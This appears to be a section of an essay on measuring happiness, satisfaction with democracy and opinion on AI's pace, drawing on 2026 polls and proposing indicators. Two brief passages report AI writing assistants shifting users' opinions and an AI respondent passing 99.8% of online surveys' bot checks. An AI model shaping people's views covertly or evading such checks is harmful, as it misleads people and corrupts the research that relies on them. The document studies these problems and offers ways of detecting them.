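### Why people's answers can mislead

People can change what they mean by a number when they rate their lives. A woman might rate her life 7 in 2026 and 7 again in 2036, although by her earlier standards it has fallen to 6. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik (2025) tried to correct for this by using people's ratings of their own past. If the woman says in 2036 that her life ten years ago was an 8, she apparently thinks it has got worse by one point. With this correction, Americans' well-being rose substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, whereas the uncorrected ratings hardly changed. Such shifts in standards may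 also help to explain why Ukrainians reported similar life satisfaction before and after Russia's full-scale invasion. However, the correction relies on memory, and people who are unhappy with the present may remember the past too fondly.

Another correction uses short descriptions of imaginary people. In 2004, Gary King and colleagues reported that Chinese respondents rated their say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, although Mexico had recently held a competitive election that removed its ruling party. Respondents also rated several imaginary people with different amounts of political influence. When the researchers compared respondents' ratings of themselves with their ratings of the imaginary people, the order of the two countries reversed. The method assumes that everyone understands the descriptions the same way.

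Even if the scale stays fixed, wants can adjust to circumstances. In 2006, Dylan Smith and colleagues studied people with a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to a bag outside the body. They found that former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than current patients did. Current patients may have adapted, or former patients may misremember. To separate these explanations, researchers can record the same people's answers before, during and after a change. They can also offer people something they have stopped asking for and see whether they take it.

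Respondents also can't report frustration they don't know about. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés to American employers and found that those with white-sounding names received 50% more calls back. A real applicant who heard nothing could not have known why. If AI systems screen tenants, similar tests could show who is losing flats and to whom. These tests work only for situations that a researcher can imitate, so they would not have detected the brother who threw out his father's letters.

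Ignorance of the alternatives is harder to correct. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of people receive balanced briefings and question experts before giving their opinions. Those opinions are closer to informed preferences, although the organizers have to decide what counts as balanced.

AI adds two further problems. It can change people's opinions before they answer, and it can answer in their place. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had about 1,500 people write about whether social media is good for society, some with an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. The texts written with that assistant leaned towards its side, and so did their writers' answers to a later survey. Sean Westwood (2025) built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the checks that online surveys commonly use to catch careless or automated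 answers.

Researchers can recruit people at random from lists of addresses, which keeps out most fake respondents, and interview some of them in person while the rest answer online. If the two groups give similar answers, the online answers are more credible. Interviews don't help with opinions that an assistant has already shaped. To detect that influence, researchers would have to ask some people to go without their assistants for a few weeks before answering, and compare their answers with those of people who kept theirs.

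### Life evaluation and democracy in 2026

The newest ladder ratings don't show a worldwide decline. According to Helliwell and colleagues, average ratings rose significantly in 79 of 136 countries between 2006–2010 and 2023–2025, and fell significantly in 41. Most of the countries with the largest falls are in or near war zones. Western industrial countries did worse than the world as a whole, with 15 significant falls and four significant rises.

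Young people's ratings vary even more between countries. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), a chapter in the same report, found that people under 25 had become happier in 85 of the 136 countries. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, their ratings had fallen by an average of 0.86 points. AI assistants can't be responsible for much of this, since most of the period came before people used them widely. The figures are useful mainly as a baseline.

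Satisfaction with democracy is lower. *Americans are more dissatisfied with how their democracy is working* (Schulman and Wike, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 19,715 people in 16 high-income countries, conducted between February and May 2026. Respondents rated their satisfaction with the way democracy was working in their country, choosing from four answers ranging from "very satisfied" to "not at all satisfied" (Pew Research Center, 2026). In the median country, 54% were dissatisfied. The figure ranged from 24% in Sweden to 77% in Greece, and was 69% in the United States.

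These numbers can change very fast. In South Korea, the share who were satisfied rose from 28% to 61% in one year, after one president was impeached and another was elected. In Japan, it rose from 24% to 44% after a change of prime minister.

Two such swings can distort an international trend. Pew Research Center reported that median dissatisfaction in 2025 was 64% across 12 high-income countries it had surveyed consistently since 2017. The 2026 median for the same countries works out at about 54%. But dissatisfaction barely changed in most of them, and if South Korea and Japan had stayed at their 2025 levels, the median would have been 65%.

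An earlier survey, Pew Research Center's *People Around the World Want Political Change* (2025), came closer to measuring frustration. Majorities in 20 of 25 countries said their political system needed major changes or complete reform, and many of the people who wanted change doubted it could happen. Still, people who want complete reform can disagree about what it should be. A socialist and a nationalist, for example, might each prefer the present system to the other's reforms.

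### How fast people want AI to develop

In late September 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, give its answer options as "too fast", "about right" and "too slow". Two earlier polls, by Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and YouGov (2026), asked whether AI was advancing "too quickly", and the results were very similar:

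| Poll of US adults | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, from Ortutay and Sanders | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The share who chose "too fast" hardly changed, even though the polls used different wording. The other two columns changed more. In Pew's poll, 16% said they weren't sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three answers, so the rise in "about right" may not reflect a real change of opinion.

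A similar-sounding poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) measured expectations rather than preferences. It found that 51% of Americans thought AI was moving faster than they had expected. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked more directly about policy. Nearly three quarters of adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. The first result combines two preferences, since someone might want heavy regulation without slow progress.

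The share of American adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), though the wording of the question changed slightly. Since 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has also asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel". The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. The spread of chatbots after 2024 doesn't seem to have changed the balance of opinion.

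Some people may use AI only because others do, like the students who stayed on TikTok, so rising use isn't enough reason to dismiss the complaints people make in polls. It also doesn't prove that people are trapped, because many may simply find chatbots useful.

The polls don't settle the matter either, because people who answered "too fast" didn't say what they would prefer instead. Some of the 64% might want a ban on more powerful models and others only to keep AI out of schools, so there might be no single change that a majority would prefer to the present situation. The question also didn't mention the drawbacks of a slower pace, such as a delay in new medicines.

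The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a national poll, published in October 2026, in which 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society and 50% thought it was good for them personally. These shares add up to 107%, so at least 7% of people must believe both. The true share could be as high as 50%, and the published totals don't narrow the range. One would expect people in a collective trap to hold both views, but someone could also hold both because they enjoy using a chatbot and worry about hackers.

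A better question would describe two arrangements and their drawbacks. For example, researchers could ask people whether they would rather live under today's rules or under a rule that every new AI model must pass a two-year safety review, which would delay useful products by two years. They could vary the delay at random to see how long a delay people would accept. If most people still chose the review when it meant waiting two years for a new cancer drug, that would be much stronger evidence than any of the polls above.

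### A practical set of indicators

No single instrument would be enough, but a country could collect the following every two years without great expense:

| Indicator | How to collect it | Nearest existing baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share who prefer the same feasible alternative | Choices between described arrangements, with costs, after a balanced briefing | None for AI, since the polls on its pace name no alternative |
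| Gap between private and collective value | Payment people want for leaving an AI service alone, and payment they would make for everyone to leave | American students' answers about TikTok and Instagram in 2023 |
| Progress on people's own goals | Ask the same people to name their three most important goals, then ask again two years later | None |
| Hidden losses | Invented applications for flats and jobs, with and without an AI assistant | Tests of discrimination by employers |
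| Response to majorities | Share of popular AI proposals that governments adopt within four years | 43% for US proposals with 80% support, 1981–2002 |
| Life evaluation | Ladder rating now, and a rating of life five years ago | World Happiness Report, without the second question |

The first row matters most because it is the only one that directly measures whether most people want a different arrangement. The other rows help explain the result. For instance, if most people prefer an alternative and governments regularly adopt what majorities want, the frustration will probably end soon. In the third row, people choose the goals themselves, which reduces the risk that the questions reflect researchers' own worries.

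Researchers also need to record how much AI people use and how common it is where they live. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks down about 1,300 Americans' answers by how much they use AI. This breakdown can't show cause and effect by itself, because people who already like AI are more likely to use it.

### What would count as evidence

One bad survey, or even three, would prove little. South Koreans' dissatisfaction with democracy stayed above 60% from 2023 to 2025 and then fell to 39%. Ten years is a more reasonable minimum. It usually includes at least two general elections, so a result that depends on who is in office has time to disappear. Any exact threshold is a matter of judgement, but the following pattern over ten years would be strong evidence of systematic frustration caused by AI:

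- In every survey, more than half of people prefer the same feasible alternative, after a briefing and at a realistic cost.
- People who use AI services want payment to leave alone but would pay for everyone to leave.
- Governments of different parties fail to adopt the alternative.
- The share who prefer it rises first and fastest where AI spreads first, and the rise comes after AI arrives.

The last item is needed because people might have been just as frustrated without AI. Suppose two groups of regions are similar except that people in one adopt AI assistants early and people in the other adopt them late. In 2026, 40% of people in each group prefer the alternative. By 2036, the share is 65% in the early group and 50% in the late group. The simplest estimate is that AI caused the 15-point difference. But competition crosses borders, and families in the late group may have lost flats and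 jobs to people with assistants in the early group. AI could then have caused some or all of the late group's 10-point rise too, so its total effect in the early group could be as much as 25 points.

Five years of such results would justify trying remedies on a small scale, because the arrangement could be harder to change after ten. If the majority shrank without any reform, researchers would have to find out whether people had learned something, had given up, or had been persuaded over years by their own assistants.

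The most informative test would be to choose cities by lottery from those that applied and let them adopt the caps. Five years later, residents could vote on whether to keep them. If 80% had wanted the caps and only 40% voted to keep them, the original majority had probably misjudged what it wanted. If 85% voted to keep them and the cities without caps were still asking for them, it would be hard to argue that people were satisfied with the contest.
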